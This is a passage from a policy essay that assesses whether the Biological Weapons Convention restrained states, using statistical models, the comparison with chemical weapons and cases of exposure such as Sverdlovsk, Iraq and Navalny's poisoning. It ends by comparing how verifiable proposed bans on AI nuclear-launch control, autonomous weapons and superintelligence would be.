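Neither of the two large drops in active programs coincides with the treaty taking effect. The number fell from seven to four between 1967 and 1973, when France, Canada and the United States stopped. It fell from six to four in the early 1990s, when Iraq stopped after losing a war and South Africa stopped as its government prepared to hand over power. The end of the Cold War, around the same time, removed some of the conflicts that had given governments a reason to arm, and it made Western pressure harder to resist. The second drop would be larger if Russia kept Yeltsin's promise to end the Soviet program, but Poor Toulabi and the American government both doubt that it did.

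### What the statistical tests found

Horowitz and Narang designed a statistical model to test whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones, and Poor Toulabi ran it again with his own list. The model estimates the chance, in each year, that a state will start seeking a weapon if it has not already done so. It accounts for wealth, land borders, domestic unrest, nuclear-armed allies, other weapons programs and treaty membership. The results are hazard ratios, where 1 means that a factor makes no difference to the yearly risk and 0.5 means that it halves the risk.

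With Poor Toulabi's list, a BWC member was about a fifth as likely as a comparable non-member to begin a biological program in a given year (a ratio of 0.209). With Horowitz and Narang's list, the ratio was 0.939, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Most of the nine states that Poor Toulabi removed belonged to the treaty, which probably explains much of the difference.

If membership itself cut the risk of starting a program to about a fifth, as the lower figure suggests, the treaty prevented roughly four programs. One party, South Africa, is known to have started one, so about five would have done so without the treaty. Preventing four would be a real achievement, though small relative to the number of parties. But this estimate does not account for the selection effect, because the model can adjust for wealth and borders but not for how much a government wanted a biological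 weapon.

The model also rests on very few cases. Poor Toulabi lists seven starts of biological weapons pursuit after 1946, two of them by Iraq, and uses eleven factors to explain them across almost 6,000 country-years. He reports the membership result as highly significant, which seems more precise than so few cases can support. If historians discovered that one more member state had secretly started a program, the number of known starts by members would double from one to two.

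The model also includes the share of all states that had signed the treaty. A norm should work partly through this share, because a widely accepted rule can put pressure on a government that hasn't joined. In Horowitz and Narang's original run, wider signature was associated with a lower risk, with a ratio of 0.199, while a state's own membership made no clear difference. In Poor Toulabi's run, the results were the other way round. The original result was also no longer statistically significant when he used the list printed in their article, which differs from the data file they had used. The share of signatories mostly rose over time, so this measure would also reflect anything else that changed over those decades.

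States with a nuclear-armed ally were about 40% as likely to begin seeking biological weapons as states without one, which fits the low-utility explanation. The ally's protection may have made the weapons less useful, although an ally such as the United States could also have pressured these states not to seek them.

Poor Toulabi then used a different method, which looks for combinations of conditions regularly followed by the same decision. Five of the seven starts involved a rival with biological weapons and low unrest at home. The other two, Rhodesia and South Africa, had high unrest and no such rival. Neither the BWC's existence nor the state's membership in it was needed to explain any of the seven.

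He does cite the treaty in explaining why states gave up biological weapons they already had, but that analysis covers only the United States and South Africa, and he admits that Nixon made his decision before the treaty existed. Using the same list, he therefore found a large effect with one method and almost none with the other. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the second method covers only states that acted and so misses any government that considered a program and dropped the idea.

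### What each position predicts

The three positions in this debate differ on which states would have had programs and when. The last column uses Poor Toulabi's dates.

| Comparison | If a norm restrained most states | If the weapons had little use | If determined states ignored the ban | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after 1975 | Fewer new programs afterwards | No particular change in 1975 | Strongly motivated states keep starting them | Five starts in 29 years, then three in 36 |
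| Parties and non-parties | Parties start fewer, and non-parties also hold back | Parties start fewer because uninterested states join | Some parties cheat | After 1975, one start by a party and two by non-parties; the Soviet Union and North Korea joined with programs running |
| Early and late joiners | Early joiners stay out of the business; late joiners stop in order to join | Early joiners have little to give up | Date of joining makes no difference | Most early joiners had no program or had stopped; one early joiner started later; North Korea joined late and kept its program |
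| Large and small powers | Both hold back | States with nuclear weapons or protection lose interest first | States that can hide a program or resist pressure cheat | Three Western nuclear powers stopped and the Soviet Union did not; most small states never started, and those that did had small programs |

Both the first and the second position predict that parties would start fewer programs, so that comparison can't decide between them. The early joiners fit the low-utility view better because most of their known programs had already ended, though a norm could still have helped keep those programs closed.

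The evidence from the great powers is mixed, since three nuclear powers gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its program. Among smaller states, the idea that biological weapons are a "poor man's nuclear bomb" has little support. Poor Toulabi found that a country's wealth made no substantive difference to whether it sought biological weapons, and many of the accusations he rejected were against developing countries.

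That leaves well over a hundred states without nuclear weapons, many of them without a nuclear ally, that as far as anyone knows never started a biological weapons program. The dates cannot show whether revulsion, the weapons' low usefulness or indifference kept them from starting one.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

Comparing biological weapons with chemical weapons is another way to separate the explanations. Chemical weapons carry a similar stigma, but soldiers have generally found them more useful on the battlefield. A separate treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to inspect members and oversee the destruction of their stocks.

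Poor Toulabi counts 17 states that pursued chemical weapons and 18 that possessed them between 1946 and 2010, compared with ten that pursued biological weapons and six that possessed them. If stigma were the main restraint, the numbers for the two kinds of weapon should have been closer.

Iraq's weapons programs support the same point within a single government. Its chemical program employed between 1,500 and 2,000 people and made about 130,000 munitions in the decade to 1991. Iraqi forces used more than 101,000 of these, many of them to stop mass attacks by Iranian infantry. The biological program employed about 100 people and filled some 200 bombs and 25 warheads, but Iraq used none of them. Saddam Hussein's government was clearly willing to use forbidden weapons, so the difference probably came from how useful its commanders thought each kind would be. Fear of retaliation may also have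 contributed, because Iraq's biological weapons were ready only when it faced a coalition that included three nuclear powers.

The chemical treaty has a better record of ending programs than the BWC. Poor Toulabi finds that ratifying it was enough by itself to explain why five states stopped possessing chemical weapons: China, India, Libya, South Korea and the United States. France stopped possessing them in 1988 because it expected the treaty, and ended its remaining offensive research when it signed in 1993. At least some of these governments gave up weapons they had considered worth keeping. Inspections may have made this easier by letting each government see that others were doing the same.

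This result follows partly from his definition, which counts a state as having ended possession once it has declared its stocks and placed them under international supervision for destruction. The treaty requires new members to do exactly that. Still, members have destroyed real weapons. But Libya gave up its stocks in exchange for relief from sanctions, so the treaty was not the only cause even in that case.

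Inspections also cannot explain why new chemical programs stopped. On Poor Toulabi's list, no state has begun seeking or acquiring chemical weapons since the 1980s, and the first inspectors did not arrive until 1997. The end of the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation for both the lack of new programs and states' willingness to destroy old stocks. The BWC dates from the middle of the Cold War, so it did not have that help when it began.

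Inspections did not end the use of chemical weapons either. Syrian government forces used them during the civil war, including after Syria joined the treaty in 2013. Assassins have used nerve agents against Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Inspectors can count the shells in a declared depot much more easily than they can find a small hidden supply. States have kept using chemical weapons despite inspections, yet they have hardly ever used biological weapons, which are not inspected, so the absence of biological warfare is due more to something other than verification.

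Low utility is the most natural explanation, but other differences between biological and chemical weapons complicate the comparison. Biological weapons may always have carried more stigma, if disease disgusts people more than gas does. Biological attacks are also easier to miss than chemical ones, and Cross and Carus think some covert killings may have gone undetected.

The lower count of biological programs has a similar weakness. Members of the chemical treaty must declare past programs to inspectors. South Korea did so on condition that the treaty's organization never name it, and researchers identified it anyway. Under the BWC, states are asked about past programs only on confidence-building forms, which no one checks, so a comparable biological program could have ended without anyone outside the country learning of it.

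The success of chemical inspections might not carry over to biological weapons either. Cross and Carus point out that states rarely keep stockpiles of biological weapons and the larger programs have relied on plants that could produce and fill weapons when needed. Chemical inspectors could watch a state burn thousands of tons of agent, but biological inspectors with the same powers would often have found only a dual-use factory.

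## What it cost a state to be caught

A ban without inspections can still deter a government that fears exposure in some other way, such as through a defector, an accident or a lost war. Whether the fear is strong enough depends on the chance of exposure (p), the exposure cost (C) and the gain the government expects from violating the ban (B). The exposure cost is whatever a state loses, in sanctions, standing or countermeasures, when others learn of its violation. Exposure deters when the chance times the cost exceeds the gain:

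p × C > B

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a secret program at 10 units. If it sees a 10% chance of exposure, only a loss above 100 units will deter it. If it sees a 50% chance, a loss above 20 is enough. Inspections work mainly by raising the chance of exposure, so a treaty without them needs much harsher penalties to deter the same government, but the BWC prescribes none.

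Gregory Lewis, who used to lead a biosecurity research group at Oxford, makes a similar argument in Paxton's collection. He writes that identifying the state behind a biological attack deters little if its leaders expect only mild punishment. He adds that deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thinks it can hide will go ahead however high the real chance of exposure.

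The formula doesn't account for delay. If leaders give a penalty ten years away half the weight of an immediate one, the penalty needed to deter them at a 50% chance of exposure doubles from 20 to 40. They may also expect to be dead or out of office by then, leaving someone else to face it. The formula also applies penalties only to guilty states, though innocent states have sometimes been penalized too.

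### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet admission

In April 1979 an accident in the Soviet biological weapons program caused an outbreak of anthrax that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Reports reached the émigré and Western press within a year. In March 1980, five years after the BWC took effect and during its first review conference, the American government publicly raised the possibility that the disease had come from a biological weapons facility.

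Proof took much longer. Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat story to American audiences in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, found it plausible. In May 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city, and their 1994 article in *Science* showed that on a single day most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military facility.

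The immediate consequences for Moscow were slight. The American government asked for consultations, Soviet officials did not change their account, and Washington did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States imposed its serious penalties of 1980, a partial grain embargo and a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, in response to the invasion of Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter had announced the embargo and threatened the boycott in January, two months before the accusation. The Sverdlovsk affair probably helped the case for more American spending on biological defense, and it gave the treaty's parties a reason to agree in 1986 to report unusual outbreaks. Neither did much to hinder the Soviet program, which kept growing.

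Pasechnik's defection in 1989 gave far better evidence to the American and British governments, which were best placed to punish the Soviet Union. They chose not to, and kept the evidence quiet, because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German unification and nuclear arms cuts, and a public scandal might have strengthened his opponents at home. They privately obtained visits to four Soviet sites in January 1991, where their hosts hid what they could.

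When Yeltsin acknowledged the program, about 17 years after the treaty took effect, Brezhnev was long dead and Gorbachev had left office. Yeltsin had not started the program and could present himself as the man who closed it. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to let one another's experts visit biological facilities. The visits petered out in the mid-1990s without Western experts ever entering Russia's main military laboratories.

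Russia then received money instead of sanctions. The United States and other governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. The clearest penalty came in 2002, when the George W. Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was committed to its arms control agreements, partly because of doubts about biological weapons. This delayed new American disarmament aid for some months, until Congress allowed a waiver. A pause in aid was a very small penalty for a program of that size, and the men who had approved the program were not punished.

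### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq suffered far more than the Soviet Union, but mostly for other reasons. The Security Council imposed sanctions in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait and almost five years before Iraq admitted producing biological weapons. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Council ruled that the ban on Iraqi oil exports would last until the country had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, which made the sanctions partly a penalty for hiding weapons.

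Iraqi officials insisted to UN inspectors that they had only done research. They admitted production in July 1995, after inspectors confronted them about imports that civilian needs could not explain. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq also admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. Exposing the programs had required a lost war, inspectors with extraordinary powers and a defector from the ruling family, and by then 21 years had passed since the first program started and ten since the second.

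The admissions hurt Iraq by weakening the case that France and Russia had been making for relief from sanctions. The inspectors also had Iraq's main biological weapons plant demolished in 1996. But we can't say how much of the later hardship was due to biological weapons, because inspectors had doubts about Iraq's other weapons too, and American officials had signalled that they would oppose lifting the sanctions while Saddam ruled. Hardly any of the hardship was a penalty for breaking the BWC, which had not fully bound Iraq until 1991. The inspectors' powers came from the terms of the ceasefire.

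Iraq's treatment in the 1980s supports this reading. During the war with Iran, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons, which violated the Geneva Protocol. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no sanctions, and the United States kept helping Iraq because it feared an Iranian victory. Iraq was punished severely only later, for concealing weapons it had never fired, after it had made enemies of the countries able to punish it.

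In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it still had biological weapons. American investigators found none. This matters for the formula because only the extra risk from cheating deters, so a government that may be punished whether or not it cheats has less reason to be honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a violator has a 50% chance of being punished and an honest state has a 30% chance. Cheating then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, and the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 10 rises from 20 to 50. Iraq is an imperfect example, because Saddam had earned much of the suspicion by lying for years and had given up the weapons late and without convincing proof, but giving them up did not prevent the invasion.

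South Africa's program came to light mostly through domestic investigations. An internal inquiry in 1992 led President F. W. de Klerk to remove a group of senior officers over covert activities. In 1994, American and British diplomats privately pressed his government, and then Nelson Mandela's, to account for the biological and chemical work. The public learned the details only after January 1997, when police arrested Wouter Basson, the program's former head, on drug charges and found trunks of its documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, held hearings in 1998, 17 years after the program began.

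South Africa suffered almost no penalty for its biological weapons. Other countries had embargoed and boycotted it because of apartheid, when they knew little about the weapons, and they had lifted those measures by the time the story came out. Nobody wanted to punish Mandela's government for what its enemies had done. Basson stood trial on charges including murder and fraud, and a judge acquitted him in 2002. In 2013 the country's medical regulator found him guilty of unprofessional conduct.

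Lewis, in Paxton's collection, sees a different problem in the South African case. The program suffered from large-scale fraud and pursued schemes that made little technical sense, which suggests that the government had poor control of it. Such a program might continue even after the country's leaders were frightened into wanting it stopped. The formula treats a state as one person weighing gains against losses, but in South Africa the people who profited from the program were not the ones who would have been harmed by its exposure.

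### The toxin that killed Alexei Navalny

The most recent case is the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a penal colony. The Russian authorities announced his death on 16 February 2024 and attributed it to natural causes. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin carried by some South American frogs, in samples from his body. In their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), the five governments called the finding conclusive and said that poisoning was "highly likely" to have killed him. They held Russia responsible because he died in its custody.

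Russia's representative to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed the Navalny poisoning allegations as "absurd insinuations," according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). He also argued that only the BWC covers toxins. If he were right, the case would fall under a treaty with no inspectors and no organization to receive a complaint.

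Two treaties cover toxins. The BWC's ban on possession applies to toxins as well as living agents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its poisonous effect. The OPCW's head explained in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the chemical treaty applies whether a poison comes from an animal or a laboratory. He added that governments could also deal with epibatidine under the BWC. Two other natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are already on the chemical treaty's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals.

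The five governments accused Russia of breaking both treaties but wrote only to the OPCW, the organization that implements the chemical weapons treaty. The BWC has no such organization. *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, an explainer by the Russian exile news outlet Meduza, gives their likely reasons. A formal complaint under the BWC goes to the Security Council, where Russia could veto an investigation after obtaining all the evidence its accusers had submitted.

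Even under that treaty, the process has been slow. On 5 March the five governments formally asked Russia for clarification, and on 10 March Britain's representative insisted on a comprehensive answer (UK Government, *National Statement of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2026). Russia responded within days. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, decided only "to remain seized of the matter" (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026). France sent the Council a further note about the request in May.

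The chemical treaty also allows members to demand an inspection on another member's territory, but none ever has. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection would probably find nothing in this case, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and removed the traces.

The European Union sanctioned six Russian researchers on 3 July, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board recorded in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541 of 3 July 2026*. Britain sanctioned seven people and two research institutes three days later. The EU also sanctioned 15 people, including judges, prosecutors and security officers, and one organization over Navalny's poisoning and death, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted*.

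These measures probably changed little for Moscow. The UK Government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* reports that Britain has sanctioned more than 3,400 people and organizations over Russian aggression, so the nine new names make up under 0.3% of the list. Britain and the EU also justified their July measures as a response to chemical weapons. Neither used the BWC as its legal basis, even though the February accusation had included it.

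The EU's published grounds for its listings show how hard it is to infer purpose from research. The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2026) infers from two papers a chemist wrote on epibatidine's clinical applications and testing that she took part in developing a chemical weapon. Scientists elsewhere have studied epibatidine as a possible painkiller since the 1990s. The other five entries are more persuasive, because they describe military researchers or people working with them, and the toxin was found in Navalny's body.

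Russia had faced heavier penalties for earlier poisonings. After Russian agents attacked the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with the nerve agent Novichok in 2018, more than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian officials. The United States imposed sanctions over both that attack and the 2020 poisoning of Navalny with a similar agent, under a 1991 law against the use of chemical and biological weapons. Given these penalties, Meduza was a bit harsh in concluding that the earlier investigations led to "very little", though this is true of the OPCW itself, which confirmed the poison in both cases without formally finding Russia in violation. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, but that vote followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

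FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tougher measures against Russia, complained four days after the epibatidine finding that OPCW members had not opened a formal investigation. In November 2026 Britain repeated the accusation at the chemical treaty's annual conference. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's main demand for investigators to identify culprits concerned the use of riot control agents in Ukraine. Britain also welcomed a unanimous decision to improve the OPCW's ability to analyze biological toxins. That decision may have a longer-lasting effect than the sanctions, since it raises the chance of catching future poisoners.

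Lewis raises the possibility that states sometimes intend to be exposed. A Soviet-designed nerve agent is a poor choice for a killer who wants to avoid suspicion of Russia, and the Kremlin may have wanted dissidents and defectors to conclude that it was responsible while it officially denied everything. If so, exposure benefits the state as well as harming it, and a higher chance of exposure could even encourage the crime. The epibatidine case fits this explanation less well, because Russian officials called the death natural and two years passed before anyone publicly identified the toxin.

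### Accusations that nobody could settle

A state can also suffer for a violation it did not commit. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with fungal toxins. Refugees had described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft, and an American laboratory had reported toxins in a few samples. Meselson and other scientists examined the yellow spots, found them full of pollen, and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. British government chemists tested many samples and found no toxins. A UN team could not reach the sites of the alleged attacks and came to no firm conclusion.

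The American government never withdrew the yellow rain charge, and a few analysts still defend it, but most specialists now reject it. Meselson was probably right about yellow rain, but he was wrong about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade. He was a careful scientist who lacked access to the relevant sites in both cases. Outsiders who heard two American accusations in two years had little means of telling which one was sound. The yellow rain charge probably made it easier for Moscow to dismiss the one about Sverdlovsk.

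Russia took its claims about Ukraine through every procedure the treaty offers. In March 2022, within weeks of its full-scale invasion, Russia alleged that the United States was funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded these laboratories, but through a program to secure dangerous pathogens and improve disease detection. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

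Russia called a consultative meeting under Article V, which took place in Geneva that August and September. American and Ukrainian officials answered the allegations in detail. Any conclusion required consensus, and therefore Russia's consent, and the parties could not agree on one. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

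Russia lost the vote, but the result only partly cleared the accused, because some of the ten abstainers may have wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers. Russia also faced few consequences for accusing others without good evidence. In April 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune reported that Medvedev was making a broader version of the same charge, claiming that Western laboratories had been breaching international rules for more than three decades.

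An honest state can do something to clear itself without a verification system. After Russia made similar claims about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia, the Georgian government invited foreign experts to inspect it in 2018. They reported finding nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Such openness can satisfy undecided governments, but it does little to stop an accuser who has a reason to persist, and Russian officials repeated the charge.

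A Soviet tour of American sites in December 1991 was no more successful. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program who defected the following year, later wrote that he saw no sign of an American weapons program on the tour. Officials in Moscow, he wrote, still wanted a report claiming to have found one. Inspections under agreed rules would at least produce a finding that neither side had written, but they could not prove that the accused state had nothing hidden in any laboratory, which is what it has to show.

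### Proposals for making violators pay

Amanda Moodie Muldowney, a specialist in weapons treaties at the American military's National Defense University, begins her essay on punishment in Paxton's collection with a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" In it, the strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments thought hard about how to detect violations of arms agreements but very little about how to respond. He expected a violator to obstruct the inspectors, claim that the other side had cheated first, accuse it of inventing the evidence, or declare the agreement obsolete. Each of these tactics gives hesitant governments an excuse to do nothing, and Moodie Muldowney writes that Russia has used all of them over the past decade.

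Iklé also thought victims would hesitate, because voters might oppose retaliation or leaders might have more urgent concerns, as Bush and Thatcher did in 1990. Moodie Muldowney adds that a government might not want to admit a biological attack because it would reveal weaknesses in its defenses or its hospitals. Since the BWC's parties cannot retaliate with biological weapons, they would need another response that was severe enough to matter but proportionate to the offense. Few have said in advance what they would do, so a would-be violator has to guess.

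Moodie Muldowney considers the possible penalties but is not very enthusiastic about any of them. Iklé dismissed public denunciation because he thought the world soon forgets, and the Sverdlovsk affair supports his view. He was almost as doubtful about sanctions. Moodie Muldowney is less doubtful, citing research that sanctions work better when many countries join in and when the target knows exactly what it must do to have them lifted. Many countries joined the sanctions on Iraq, but the terms for lifting them were not really clear once American officials had tied them to Saddam's departure.

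The Security Council can order sanctions or force, but Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria's government after its chemical attacks. Moodie Muldowney still wants governments to keep using the Council, because it is the only body the BWC names for this purpose and some states will accept no other. She also takes up Iklé's suggestion that legislatures authorize quick military action in advance, and notes that armed forces can now retaliate with cyberattacks as well. A threat of force might have frightened a small country, but it is hard to imagine anyone attacking the Soviet Union over a hidden laboratory.

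Her most promising suggestion is to prosecute individuals. Under universal jurisdiction, a country's courts can try certain grave crimes committed abroad by foreigners. Germany, France and Sweden have opened cases over Syria's chemical attacks, and in 2023 Syrian activists proposed an international tribunal that could begin with six to eight states. Personal liability would address one gap in the formula, because a scientist or minister could still face arrest after the government that gave the orders had fallen. But it would not work quickly. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he had been a sitting president when judges issued it. He had since lost power, so the judges could seek a new warrant, but a leader who expects to stay in office has less to fear.

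Moodie Muldowney recommends combining these measures, so that one may work where another fails, and warns against expecting fast results. Lewis is also cautious about how much it would help to trace attacks to those responsible. He guesses that doing it well would cut future biological weapons activity by 10 to 25 per cent. He supposes that about half the weapons' attraction is being able to attack secretly, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that. These are one expert's rough estimates, not based on data. He thinks better intelligence on secret programs would do more, because it could also deter a government that wanted to build a weapon in secret and then reveal it.

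### How far exposure was costly

Exposure mostly did little harm to the states whose biological weapons programs came to light. Iraq suffered heavily, but because it had invaded a neighbor and lost. The Soviet Union and South Africa suffered so little that a leader who knew the outcome in advance would have had little reason to act differently.

But fear of exposure had already failed to deter the states in these cases, so the cases may understate its effect. They exclude governments that dropped the idea of a biological weapons program for fear of a scandal. Some of those governments may have been more vulnerable than Moscow because they depended on foreign aid or trade and had a press able to pursue the story. Canada's worries about publicity in the 1960s suggest that an open society can feel this pressure even before a treaty exists.

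A modest penalty can be enough if the temptation is small. In the formula's invented units, if the chance of exposure is 20%, a penalty of only 5 is enough to deter a government that values a program at 1 rather than 10. If Cross and Carus are right that most governments saw little use in biological weapons, embarrassment and a few sanctions could have deterred many of them. But nothing that has happened to an exposed violator since 1975 seems enough to deter a government that valued the weapons as highly as the Soviet leadership did, unless that government also expected to lose a war.

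## How proposed AI prohibitions compare with the ban on biological weapons

Several proposed bans on artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to work without reliable inspections. They would prohibit AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, certain weapons that choose their own targets, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. These proposals differ from one another as much as they differ from the BWC, so the history of biological weapons is a better guide to some than to others.

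### What the proposals forbid and where they stand

The narrowest proposal concerns nuclear launch. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces, for example to detect incoming missiles. The two leaders did not define human control or agree on a way to check it, and by late 2026 their governments had not turned the statement into a treaty.

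Even this narrow rule could be hard to apply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect the armed forces' information systems and use AI to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the plan's priorities is to include nuclear command and control. An officer with a few minutes to act on a computer's assessment would still formally be in control, but might have little choice about accepting it.

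Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict all others. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position.

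Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

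Many governments wanted more than this. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 had backed a call for negotiations. But the parties decide by consensus, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a campaigner blames some states for using that rule to block progress.

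The broadest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a short statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not explain how governments would enforce the ban.

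*A Narrow Path* (2024) is the campaign group ControlAI's plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would cap the computing used to train an AI system, track the specialized chips used for training, and outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Governments have not used either plan as the basis for negotiations.

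### Why some weapons are easier to check than others

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, offers a theory of which technologies states can control by agreement. They look at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. They don't think dual use alone can explain why some agreements fail, because almost every technology has some civilian use.

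If military and civilian uses look alike, other governments need better intelligence or closer inspections to catch a violation. Outsiders can tell a warship from a cargo ship by its guns and armor, but a culture of bacteria grown for weapons has no such marks to set it apart from a civilian one. It also matters whether the military and civilian versions need different factories, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one to the other.

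Inspections are riskier for the host country when the technology is widely used, because they can expose unrelated secrets. An inspector at a nuclear fuel plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and valuable commercial products. An inspection may also reveal too little to confirm compliance, even if it exposes such secrets.

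Vaynman and Volpe applied this theory to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five of them changed over time, so they count twice, for a total of 29 cases.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used? | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology to 1970 | Agreements on both |
| No | Narrowly | Nuclear and chemical technology; biological technology to 1953; rockets to 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology; the Geneva Protocol for biological weapons; no agreement on the rest |
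| Yes | Widely | Ships, submarines, torpedoes, airplanes, helicopters, airships, air defenses, cruise missiles, early drones, armored vehicles, artillery, machine guns, modern firearms, explosives, lasers, railcars | Agreements, mostly checked through national intelligence or limited inspections; victors imposed those on airships, railcars and torpedoes |
| No | Widely | Biological technology since 1953; cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology since 1970; motor vehicles | No agreement except the BWC |

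Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the "dead zone." Their main example is the failure of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so each side would have needed to inspect the other's spacecraft closely. But the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose sensitive information about American systems and create "an unacceptable risk."

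They judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory. This evidence is weakened because they scored the technologies themselves and already knew how the negotiations had turned out. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and for motor vehicles they found no sign that states had considered an agreement.

### Where biotechnology and AI fall

Biotechnology's place in the dead zone is doubtful. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biological and chemical technology the same scores. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, few military units use the weapons, and civilian industry is widespread. Yet they class inspections as feasible for chemical technology and put biological technology in the dead zone. International inspectors have monitored the chemical industry since 1997, so a large civilian industry does not by itself rule inspections out.

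Soviet secrecy probably explains the BWC's lack of verification better than the size of the biotechnology industry, which barely existed at the time. Volpe writes in Paxton's collection that the uses of biotechnology multiplied after scientists learned to modify organisms genetically in 1973, and that American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. Both came after the BWC opened for signature. Volpe says the treaty's drafters foresaw some of this growth, but left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory.

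AI fits the dead zone better than biotechnology does. Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies because they counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so their claims about it are predictions. They expect military and civilian AI to look alike from the outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect armed forces to use AI for many tasks, whereas only a few specialized units ever handled biological weapons. Inspecting military AI could therefore reveal much more than inspecting a biological weapons program.

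This prediction applies best to bans that allow civilian AI and forbid some military uses. A ban on superintelligence would apply to everyone, so inspectors would not need to know whether a system was military or commercial. They would still have to tell forbidden AI from permitted AI, which the draft treaty makes easier by limiting the amount of computing. The BWC's general purpose criterion depends on intention instead. A limit on computing is easier to check than a limit on purpose, but it also forbids large projects that are harmless.

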